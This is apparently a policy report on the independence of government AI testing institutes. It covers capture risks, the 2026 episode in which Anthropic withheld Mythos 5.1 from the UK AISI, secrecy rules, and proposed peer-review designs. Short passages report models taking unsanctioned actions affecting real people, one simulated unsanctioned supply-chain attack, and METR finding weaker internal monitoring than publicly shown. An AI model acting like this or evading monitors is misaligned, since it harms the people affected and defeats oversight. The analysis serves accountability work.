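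In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the members would concentrate on the science of measurement, and presents public trust as vital to the adoption of AI. A narrower technical purpose may make agreement easier, but it also takes the Network further from the question of how its members are governed.

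In 2026 the Network has worked on how to test models. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement, including that evaluators should set clear objectives and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. The Network completed its first guidance document in July, around a meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), published under the Network's initials, covers automatically scored tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. A developer would have most reason to press for a gentler conclusion in these areas.

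Some of the advice would still help a reviewer who was looking for capture. Evaluators should keep full logs and record the exact version of the model. They should tune their methods on one part of the test material, typically 70–80% of it, and report results only from questions they had set aside. The guidance also recommends that evaluators preregister their plans, writing them down and approving them before they begin work on the model. If an institute dropped a planned test after a developer objected, the plan would still list it.

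Evaluators are advised to check that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to catch technical faults in how a model is running, but it could favour developers. An evaluator who follows the advice will look for mistakes after a result that contradicts the developer's and may not look after one that agrees. An institute could correct for this by also checking a sample of the results that match.

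The guidance has no rule about who may own an evaluator, pay it or edit its report. It is addressed to outside evaluators, as the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) confirms, so it places no obligations on the members who wrote it. Their next documents will focus particularly on AI agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network appears to have published no newer guidance as of early December 2026.

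### Texts that could be adapted

Engineers have long had standards for the independence of product testers. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies into three types. A type A body is independent of everyone with a stake in the product, and neither it nor the legal entity it belongs to may design, make, supply, buy, own or use the items it inspects. A type B body is a separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation. A type C body also belongs to an organisation with a stake in the product but may inspect for outsiders if it keeps inspection separate from the rest of the business.

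On a literal reading, AISI might not qualify as type A because its parent department has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic about using their AI. This may seem harsh for a body with no commercial interest in either company, but it shows how a precise rule can reveal a connection that a general promise of independence would leave unexamined.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, is less rigid. A laboratory must not let "commercial, financial or other pressures" compromise its impartiality. It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its ownership, contracts and staff, and show how it removes or reduces them. National accreditation bodies check laboratories against the standard, and their foreign counterparts evaluate the accreditation bodies. An AI institute could apply for accreditation now, but if it kept a good register of risks, it might pass even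 with poor access agreements.

Under Article 70 of the EU's AI Act, the national authorities that enforce the Act must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The article does not apply to the AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models. However, the Act requires the experts on the scientific panel that advises the office to be independent of developers and to publish declarations of interests.

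The most specific conditions come from people who evaluate AI models. More than 100 evaluators and supporters signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) after the heads of several leading companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. The document says an evaluation organisation should not be owned or governed by a developer, do other significant business with it, or take payment that depends on the findings. The organisation should also keep full editorial control and be open about the terms of its access.

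The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a US federal body accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, so that companies could not pick auditors with a reputation for leniency. An industry fee would fund the system, but participation would be voluntary, so companies might have some influence over it by threatening to leave.

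| Text | Who must comply | Independence from government | Independence from industry | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Principles | Human rights institutions | Detailed | Not mentioned | Loss of A status |
| Global Privacy Assembly rules | Data protection authorities | General | General | No membership |
| EU data protection law | Data protection authorities | Complete | Complete | Court case against the state |
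| ISO/IEC 17020, type A | Inspection bodies | Only if the government has a stake in the product | Detailed | No type A accreditation |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories | General | General, with named risks | No accreditation |
| EU AI Act, Article 70 | National AI authorities | General | General | Court case against the state |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Private evaluators | Outside the letter's focus | Detailed | Loss of credibility |

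### Requirements that an institute could fail

No single text in the table would be enough for a public AI institute, which can come under pressure from ministers and developers at once. A standard could combine the more precise parts of several. The draft below has eight requirements, each of which a reviewer with access to files and staff could check. Its time limits are starting points for negotiation.

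| Requirement | The institute fails if |
|---|---|
| Keep promotion away from testing | The managers who approve findings are also responsible for the industry's growth or exports |
| Give the head a fixed term of at least four years | The government dismisses the head without publishing its reasons |
| Take no benefits from developers | It accepts money, gifts or free services beyond the access it needs for a test |
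| Publish access agreements within 60 days, except for security details | An agreement stays secret, or lets a developer choose the tests, change conclusions or end access because of a finding |
| Limit developers' comments on drafts to 20 working days | A developer takes longer, or the institute cannot produce every draft with a reason for each change |
| Keep conflicted staff off a case | Somebody works on a company's model while holding its shares, while discussing a job there, or within two years of leaving it |
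| List every completed test within 90 days | A test is missing from the public list, or the list gives neither a result nor a reason for withholding it |
| Record outside instructions | An official outside the institute asks for a change or delay and the institute keeps no written record |

Based on the public record, CAISI would fail the first requirement because of its duty to promote American AI. Both CAISI and AISI would fail the fourth because outsiders know only the outlines of their access agreements.

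The rule on staff allows hiring from developers but restricts which models people may test. A small institute might still struggle to find two qualified testers with no recent tie to the company concerned, but it could borrow one from another member of the Network. The rule should also cover staff on loan, as the example of the Indian commission's police investigators shows.

A network that adopted these requirements should publish each member's result on each requirement. A single grade would hide the difference between an institute that listed a test three weeks late and one that let a developer rewrite its conclusions.

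### The risk of excluding the most important institutes

Strict entry rules might shut out the institutes whose independence matters most. If they excluded the American centre, the network would lose the member whose government has the most influence over leading developers, and the other members would no longer review the centre. The US government has already stayed away from one review it disliked, its 2025 human rights review.

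American law may also rule out some forms of independence. The Federation of American Scientists points to recent Supreme Court decisions that have constrained the independence of federal agencies. Partly for this reason, the draft's second requirement obliges a government to explain a dismissal but does not forbid it, so an American president could comply without giving up any legal power.

GANHRI avoids much of the problem by grading its members and letting those with a B stay. The Network could likewise keep all ten members and reserve full status for institutes that meet every requirement. Current members could have a few years to comply, but the deadline would have to be firm, because India's commission kept its A grade for well over a decade after reviewers first raised concerns.

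A lower grade would also need to carry a penalty. A human rights institution that loses its A grade can no longer speak in its own right at the UN, but the Network has no comparable privilege to withdraw. It could create one if members agreed to accept test results only from institutes with full status. CSIS warns that companies would face high costs if ten jurisdictions each used a different measure of safety, so a developer would gain if its home institute's results counted abroad. It might then press its own government to meet the standard, much as banks press governments to get off FATF's grey list. The incentive would be weak for now, because most members cannot require developers to submit to tests.

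## Unequal access between states that host frontier developers and others

The Network's members could adopt strict rules on independence and still hesitate to apply them to the United States. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the institutes most exposed to capture are in countries that foreign reviewers depend on for models, information and goodwill. If a British expert criticised the American AI centre, for example, Britain's own institute might lose early access to American models. Nuclear regulators seldom have this problem, because a French expert who criticises Japan's regulator can still inspect French reactors.

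### Expertise, models and retaliation

| | Expertise in testing | Access to frontier models | Power to retaliate against a critical reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Deep in companies, thin in the government's centre | Hosts most of the leading developers | Strong |
| China | Deep in companies and research institutes | Hosts most of the others | Strong, but few foreign institutes depend on it |
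| United Kingdom | The best-funded government testing body | Relies on American companies | Weak against the United States |
| European Union | Growing | Can demand it by law | Moderate, through fines and its market |
| Other members of the Network | Mostly small teams | Rely on foreign companies | Weak |

Expertise is the least one-sided of the three. AISI recruited from leading developers and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, a transatlantic think tank. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who thinks AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Several institutes, including the American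 one, also use AISI's testing software, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A British reviewer could therefore probably follow American test records without much help.

Testers need access to models to maintain their expertise, however. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with configurations and security details that it did not publish. With each new generation of models, an institute that lost this access would know less about how developers build safeguards, and its staff would become less useful as reviewers.

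The US government can cut off foreign access to frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even the company's foreign employees, and Anthropic cut off every customer because it had no other easy way to comply, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). By July the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models from both developers, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

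Retaliation could therefore deprive a country of more than a few tests. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that defenders of British networks increasingly rely on models that Washington has shown it can withdraw. In the repeated game between reviewers and hosts, a reviewer who gained 3 from candour and lost 1 in every later round was candid only if the discount factor was below 0.75. If the loss rises to 6 for an institute that depends on American models, the threshold drops to 3/(3+6), or about 0.33, and the reviewer stays silent unless it cares very little about the future. For an American reviewing a small foreign institute, the loss might be only 0.25, which puts the threshold at about 0.92. These losses are invented, but their order is probably right. Reviews among such unequal members would tend to be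 franker about the weak than about the strong.

### The withholding episode of September and October 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a restricted model for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had given the model to American testing organisations but not to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which it had never bypassed before. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, released the same week.

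On 22 September both companies launched more models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. President Trump objected more broadly to "globalist" organisations interfering in the development of American models (Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026)).

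Neither company objected publicly. Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request and declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is unclear from public reports which models, if any, it held back.

The British government also said little in public. After AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said that the institute continued to work closely with industry, "including Anthropic". *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials privately feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. On 25 September, a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had made its request. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the administration privately.

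The lobbying seems to have worked. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Google DeepMind has its main laboratory in London but is American-owned, so Britain apparently needed the US government's permission to test models that people in London had helped to build.

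Cavanaugh and Camilleri's 17-day figure for the interruption matches the gap between the two newspaper reports. Nobody has published the date of the request, and Anthropic had been withholding Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico broke the story. The government may have made an earlier private request, or Anthropic may have guessed what it wanted.

The company might also have been reacting to AISI's findings. On 4 August the institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, a figure given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic withheld its next model four weeks later, and a reviewer worried about capture would look for this kind of response to an embarrassing finding. But Anthropic also had a respectable reason for caution, since AISI had deliberately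 given the model internet access during the tests, and Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards while it tightened security. AISI had also found OpenAI's agents misbehaving, and OpenAI still submitted Astra. Anthropic and AISI published parallel reports on the incident on 23 October, so their relations had evidently survived.

The episode did not stop AISI from publishing unfavourable findings either. On 28 September, while the White House's request was still in force, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had tested Astra before the dispute became public, so a similar finding about a model it received after Narayan's lobbying would be stronger evidence of its candour.

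### What the episode implies for a review of American testing

The White House was able to interrupt a foreign government's testing programme without a new law, by making a request with which at least one developer appears to have complied. A foreign reviewer who doubted one of the American centre's findings and wanted to repeat the test on the same unreleased model would need consent from both the developer and the administration. The reviewer would also find it hard to check whether the centre had followed the government's testing rules, because the White House planned to show those rules only to participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

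The reversal restored permission to share models but did not oblige anyone to share them. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote after the Mythos 5.1 decision that a British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The reversal is some evidence against this view, since the administration changed course within weeks for the sake of an ally, but Britain is an unusually close one. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that the partnership rests on the two countries' membership in an intelligence-sharing alliance. Most members of the Network do not belong to that alliance. The EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months before it could test Mythos 5, and by then Anthropic had a newer version.

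However, all of this concerned access to models, and nobody was trying to review an institute. A reviewer could check most signs of capture without access to a model. Employment histories, declarations of shares, access agreements and successive drafts of a report are administrative records, and the official's argument about securing American systems first would not apply to most of them. The events of September are little guide to whether the administration would open those records. It might refuse for other reasons, or it might agree, as earlier administrations did when IAEA teams came to examine the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

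### China's place outside the Network

China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a coalition of existing universities and research bodies. Some of them, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build models themselves, which gives the association a more direct conflict of interest than the American centre or AISI has. China is not a member of the Network, so a review limited to members would leave out the country with the second-largest group of frontier developers.

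There is little evidence of contact between the Chinese body and other institutes in 2026. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits AISI with keeping Britain "in touch with the US and China", which could mean regular contact or only that Britain keeps up with their technology. Bradley can imagine institutes sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but this sounds more like a hope than a description of a working channel.

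Foreigners can nevertheless examine many Chinese models, because the companies let anyone download them. The American centre did not need Beijing's help to assess GLM-5.2. Outsiders cannot see how Chinese testers treat Chinese companies, or whether the government softens their findings. If China joined a peer review, it would include the two governments with the strongest reasons to expose each other's failures. But each could dismiss the other's criticism as hostile, and the United States might leave. China's invitation to the IAEA in 2025 shows that it will accept foreign reviewers in a sensitive industry, although that review was friendly.

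### What other states can bargain with

The EU has the strongest position because European law lets the AI Office compel developers to cooperate, while AISI can only ask them to. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act also let the Office appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. The Office has power over companies but not over the American centre, though it could still expose weak American testing. If it found a serious fault in a model that the centre had publicly passed, outsiders could ask why the American testers had missed the fault or kept quiet about it, and they would not need the US government's consent to make the comparison.

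But the Act applies only to models that developers place on the European market, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations. A developer can delay a European release if it fears what the Office will find. RUSI also notes that developers are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. If a European demand conflicted with an American export order, an American company would probably obey its own government first.

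Customers outside the United States have some bargaining power too. RUSI argues that unpredictable American restrictions push other countries towards Chinese models they can run on their own computers, and Singapore's national programme already builds on one from Alibaba. American companies that want to keep these markets have a reason to support testing that foreign governments trust. But a government that used this bargaining power by refusing American models would deprive its own businesses and network defenders of them.

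Several countries also control things that developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of the memory. Countries with spare electricity can set conditions for new data centres. But a government is unlikely to halt chip exports to see the American centre's files, particularly if it relies on American military protection, and developers can often build data centres elsewhere. This leverage is better suited to negotiations over AI policy as a whole, in which a review might be one modest item.

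*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that many governments lack the knowledge to examine AI developers and rely on the companies to regulate themselves. Together, the Network's smaller institutes could form a review team that none could supply alone. They could also spread the risk of retaliation, because Washington would find it more awkward to cut off eight countries over a joint report than to punish one. If the Americans excluded AISI, they would lose some of the help it provides, since it tests developers' security for free and has worked with both the American centre and the companies to fix weaknesses.

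Developers dislike repeating similar tests for every government, so they might support a network whose members recognise one another's results. But according to CEPA, OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a standards forum led by the United States, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported an American standards body. If an American test becomes the one that everyone accepts, foreign institutes will have less to offer and less reason to expect to see how the Americans carry it out. Other governments would be in a better position if they first agreed on which results to accept and what they would want to know about the institute that produced them. Britain may be able to arrange this in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to use the presidency to seek common safety standards.

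### Whether review would bind only weak states

Sceptics can find support in other fields. The IMF did not assess the United States until after a financial crisis that had started there, and its staff admitted they felt unable to be too critical of the largest shareholders. The US government did not attend its human rights review in 2025. No G7 country was on FATF's grey list in February 2021.

Large states do submit to peer review, and it sometimes has consequences for them. Britain eventually changed its bribery law after criticism from the OECD Working Group on Bribery. FATF evaluates G7 members under the same procedures as other countries and publishes the reports. China and the United States have invited nuclear reviewers, although they decided for themselves whether to request a review and what to publish.

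The difference lies mostly in the terms of review. Large states have been able to join late, choose a voluntary review or press for changes to the wording, and the reviews that worked best against them gave them few chances to do so. Britain, for example, had no vote on the OECD's report, and other members had a commercial motive to be strict because their companies competed with British ones for contracts. Few members of an AI review would have that motive, since most have no frontier developer that would lose sales if an American institute were lenient.

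A review without the United States would still have some value. AISI tests many of the leading American models, and a team from Canada, Japan and Singapore, for example, could examine whether it softens its findings to keep access to them. The reviewers would learn something about the pressure that American developers apply, even without visiting the American centre. But a review that covered only small institutes that seldom receive unreleased models would focus on the places where capture could do the least damage.

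The IMF avoided that outcome in 2010 by making assessments compulsory for the countries with the most important financial sectors, including the United States. An equivalent rule for AI would start with the countries that host the most capable developers. The IMF's board could impose its rule on members, but the Network has no such power and would need American consent.

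## Secrecy as a barrier to foreign review

Even if the US government agreed to a review of its AI testing, it could refuse to show the reviewers most of the files. A test report might explain how a model helps someone break into a power company's network, and its editing history might show that a manager toned the report down after a call from the developer. A reviewer looking for capture needs to know about the call but not the method of attack, and the same file may contain both.

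### What testers keep secret

The most dangerous material concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons. To find out whether a model could help with either, testers set it tasks that resemble real attacks or laboratory work and record where it succeeds. An attacker could learn from a full record which model to use and how to get around its safeguards. Some tasks may draw on intelligence, for example about a foreign government's hacking methods, and publishing those tasks might reveal how an agency learned of the methods. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they train their models.

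President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 made some of this secret by calling for classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which has public criteria for classifying AI by risk. The American threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the government shares it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". If the NSA left one company's model off the list, outsiders could not check whether it had treated a rival's model the same way.

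### The end of the American centre's public reports

On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the pause in CAISI's public reports. According to Gizmodo's account of the article, the pause was to last while the administration implemented the June order.

There was a reasonable case for a short pause, because the order had changed the secrecy rules and the centre could hardly publish cyber results before it knew which were classified. But the administration finished its new testing framework around 1 August, and in November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing, although its GLM-5.2 assessment had come out in July. Security may not have been the only reason. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models, and Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI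 capability reports amid national security push* that the halt intensified a wider debate in Washington on the same question.

ABC News dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, but at least one senator had raised the matter earlier. In a letter dated 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd accepted that foreign adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with models, and he welcomed the NSA's involvement. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. The centre could satisfy much of this argument by publishing only its reports on Chinese models, which would not reveal any leniency towards American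 developers.

### The unreleased testing framework

The June order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and to settle which "trusted partners" would also get early access. The White House never planned to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found it unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

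The Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that the executive branch is choosing, without outside oversight, which companies can release their models and which customers get them. It also accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies. These are a plaintiff's claims, but the framework and the list of partners would help to test them.

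The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information reported in November that the administration still declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the official letter of 30 October and its attached index. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
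|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, and the exemption for internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | The exemption for internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling developers which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and commercial confidentiality |

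The letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Axios had reported in August that the June order designated the benchmarks as classified, but not the framework. Both accounts can be true, because officials can classify a document separately, but a reviewer would want to know who did so and when. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

### A different remedy for each obstacle

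| Obstacle | Who can remove it | American example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal classification | Officials with the power to classify and declassify | Cyber benchmarks | Security clearances for reviewers, under an agreement between governments |
| Administrative refusal | Managers, ministers or the White House | The pause in public reports | A legal duty to publish, with deadlines |
| Commercial confidentiality | The developer, or a government willing to limit its promises to developers | Customer lists used to choose trusted partners | Non-disclosure agreements for reviewers, and limits on what access agreements can keep secret |

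A foreign expert with a clearance could read the benchmarks, but a manager could still withhold an unclassified report. A duty to publish would help with the report, but it should not extend to instructions for an attack. If a developer supplied information in confidence, the institute may be unable to share it even with a cleared reviewer unless the access agreement allows it.

Governments can also cite several grounds for secrecy at once. If an American court rejected the national security claim for the framework, the government could still withhold it on the other two grounds. American judges can read disputed records in private before ruling, which gives some protection against exaggerated claims. A foreign review team lacks this power, so the host would need to agree beforehand to give a reason for each passage it withholds and to name the official responsible.

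### The security case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that an institute can publish a wrongly withheld report later, but cannot take back a working method of attack once it has revealed it. Fixing a flaw in a model may not help if the method also works on other models, or if the weakness is in hospital or power company software that takes months to repair.

Short summaries can be dangerous too. An attacker who reads that a model failed at one step of a biological task but succeeded at the rest learns where to seek human help. Several harmless-looking reports may together reveal what an intelligence agency can detect. Publishing the benchmarks would also spoil them as tests, since developers could train their models on the questions. A developer that knew the exact threshold for government scrutiny could aim just below it.

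Each foreign reviewer is another person who could leak what they see, and their own government might press them to report it, particularly if that government is trying to build a rival model. A single leak could also persuade developers to stop supplying unreleased models, and the public would then lose the testing as well as the report.

This is a strong case for protecting the content of tests, but a much weaker one for protecting the record of who asked for a change to a report, which no attacker could use against a power company. Officials can use a valid reason for withholding one page to withhold the whole file, and outsiders cannot check whether they have done so. When Britain cited national security in the BAE case, OECD examiners were not convinced that prosecutors had tested the claim.

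### How withheld examples changed METR's view

A review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that secret material can affect a reviewer's judgment. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which includes an appendix on how it monitors the use of its models inside the company, but METR's reviewers worked from the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

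The withheld examples therefore changed METR's view of a safeguard but not its overall verdict. Anthropic may have had a good reason to remove them, since an account of how monitoring failed could help somebody evade it. A government institute would have similar reasons to withhold evidence, and the evidence most damaging to a developer will often be the most sensitive. Outsiders who see only the published part would tend to be too favourable, even if nobody intended to mislead them.

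Anthropic, a company rather than a government body, could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that its comments did not change their conclusions. METR had better terms and far more access to private data for a second review in November. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR had the right to disclose whether the company had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A foreign review team could ask a host government for the same right of disclosure.

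### How inspectors examine other secret sites

Governments already let foreigners examine some of their most closely guarded sites. Since 1996 the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) has sent teams to review how countries protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016) counted 74 missions to 46 states, including France, Britain and the United States, by October 2016. A mission usually has five to nine experts and lasts two weeks. The team can review the national system of laws and regulators and visit particular facilities.

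The IAEA gives the whole report its highest level of confidentiality, and the host decides whether to release any of it. The press release usually gives the dates and the team leader's name but no findings. Nilsson and colleagues point out that the public therefore learns almost nothing about whether a country's nuclear security works. They note that most information about the national system is not confidential, unlike details of guards and alarms at a particular site. The Netherlands, Hungary and Canada have published the findings about their national systems. An AI institute could similarly separate findings about its management from findings about models.

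The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides a way to inspect sites without revealing everything in them. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of a site at short notice. The host can then use "managed access", which allows it to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether banned or controlled substances are present. It can also restrict inspectors to a certain number of buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

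This last duty would help in a review of an AI institute, because a host that withheld a page would still have to give the reviewers an answer. But the method has little track record in real disputes. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps partly because governments feared that others would request one in return.

### Checking the process without the content

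A team with security clearances could apply managed access to an institute's files in the following way.

1. The governments sign a security agreement. The host can object to a particular reviewer for a stated reason but does not choose the replacement.
2. The institute lists every test, using codes such as "Model C" and "Finding 4" for models and weaknesses. The team compares the list with records that managers would find hard to alter. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the American framework provides for detailed logs of who accesses a model, which should reveal a test missing from the list.
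3. The team takes every case in which a report was late, unpublished or milder than its first draft, and adds a random sample of the rest.
4. A security officer blacks out dangerous details in each draft but leaves the severity ratings, dates, editors' names and stated reasons. Each blacked-out passage keeps the same code in every draft, so the team can see if one disappears.
5. The team puts the drafts in order alongside emails, meeting records and instructions from other offices.
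6. Reviewers interview the testers without managers present. They ask who proposed each change and why, not how the attack works.
7. If the reason for a change is technical, one specialist acceptable to both sides reads the full text in a secure room. The specialist tells the team only whether the evidence supports the change, does not support it, or leaves the matter unclear.

Suppose the file shows that testers rated Finding 4 "severe" on 3 March, the developer complained on 5 March, and a manager changed the rating to "moderate" the next day. If there was no new test and no stated reason, the team has a serious warning sign, even if it doesn't know whether Finding 4 concerns a virus or a computer network.

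The random sample matters because an institute may keep its early drafts off the record. If it had 40 seemingly ordinary reports, and managers had improperly softened four of them, the chance that a sample of ten would include at least one of the four is:

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%

A sample of 20 would raise the chance to about 95%. If the managers chose the sample, the chance could be zero. Even with a good sample, reviewers would have to recognise the problem, probably from an interview.

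### What the check would miss

Files record changes, so this method works badly when the first draft was already too lenient. Testers who expect managers to reject a severe rating may never propose one. They may also choose an easy test, or share the developer's view that a risk is unimportant. The drafts would then look consistent, and only an expert who examined the test itself would have much chance of spotting the weakness.

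Some pressure leaves no record at the institute. A developer might telephone a minister, or a White House official might use the American centre's informal reporting line to give an instruction in person. The security officer who blacks out the drafts also works for the host and could black out an embarrassing comment by claiming that it reveals a dangerous detail. The specialist could check a few of the blacked-out passages, but not every page.

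A confidential report would also go first to the government that may have tolerated the problem. It could help a minister who did not know about the capture, or a later government with different interests. A parliamentary committee with access to secrets could use it to question officials. But a government content with the capture could ignore the report and tell voters that foreign experts had examined the institute. The IMF's confidential warning about Iceland's banks, for example, did not help savers abroad.

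The team could reduce this danger by agreeing before the visit on a short public statement that the host could edit only to remove classified facts. It could give the number of reports examined, how many ratings became milder or harsher after developers commented, and how many of those changes had no recorded justification. It should also state whether the host had withheld anything that mattered to the conclusions. These figures would give parliaments and journalists a reason to question an institute that often softened its findings, without revealing which model was dangerous.

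## Designs for a peer review of AI institutes

No published proposal for reviewing AI institutes appears to be aimed at capture by developers. Most proposals are for checking companies, with government testers as the checkers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes an approach in which government bodies verify companies' claims about risk. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body that would ask laboratories and funds who controls them and state publicly whether their answers withstand scrutiny. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) covers governments, but its indicators include some that a captured institute could meet, such as membership of the Network and participation in joint evaluations.

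### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest proposal. It calls for an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries instead of companies. The organization would check whether a country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them, probably by judging results as FATF does. Other countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell it advanced chips. A country might have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Violators would then be punished by default, and governments would have to act to prevent it.

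Under this proposal, each country's regulator would still deal with its own companies, because foreign inspectors might carry away trade secrets. The certifiers would therefore rely on the regulator for information, even if it were captured and had the most reason to hide the problem. Smaller countries could ask the new organisation to monitor their firms directly, but Trager and colleagues expect the states with the most advanced firms to do their own monitoring. They call industry capture of standards bodies "an ever-present concern", but their test for certification is whether a regulator can enforce the rules, and a captured regulator may be able to enforce them but choose not to.

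### Compulsory audits in aviation

Much of this design comes from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, launched compulsory audits in January 1999 because of widespread concern about weak national oversight, according to ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution*. The auditors examine each state's aviation regulator, not its airlines. By the end of 2024 they had audited 187 of the 193 member states.

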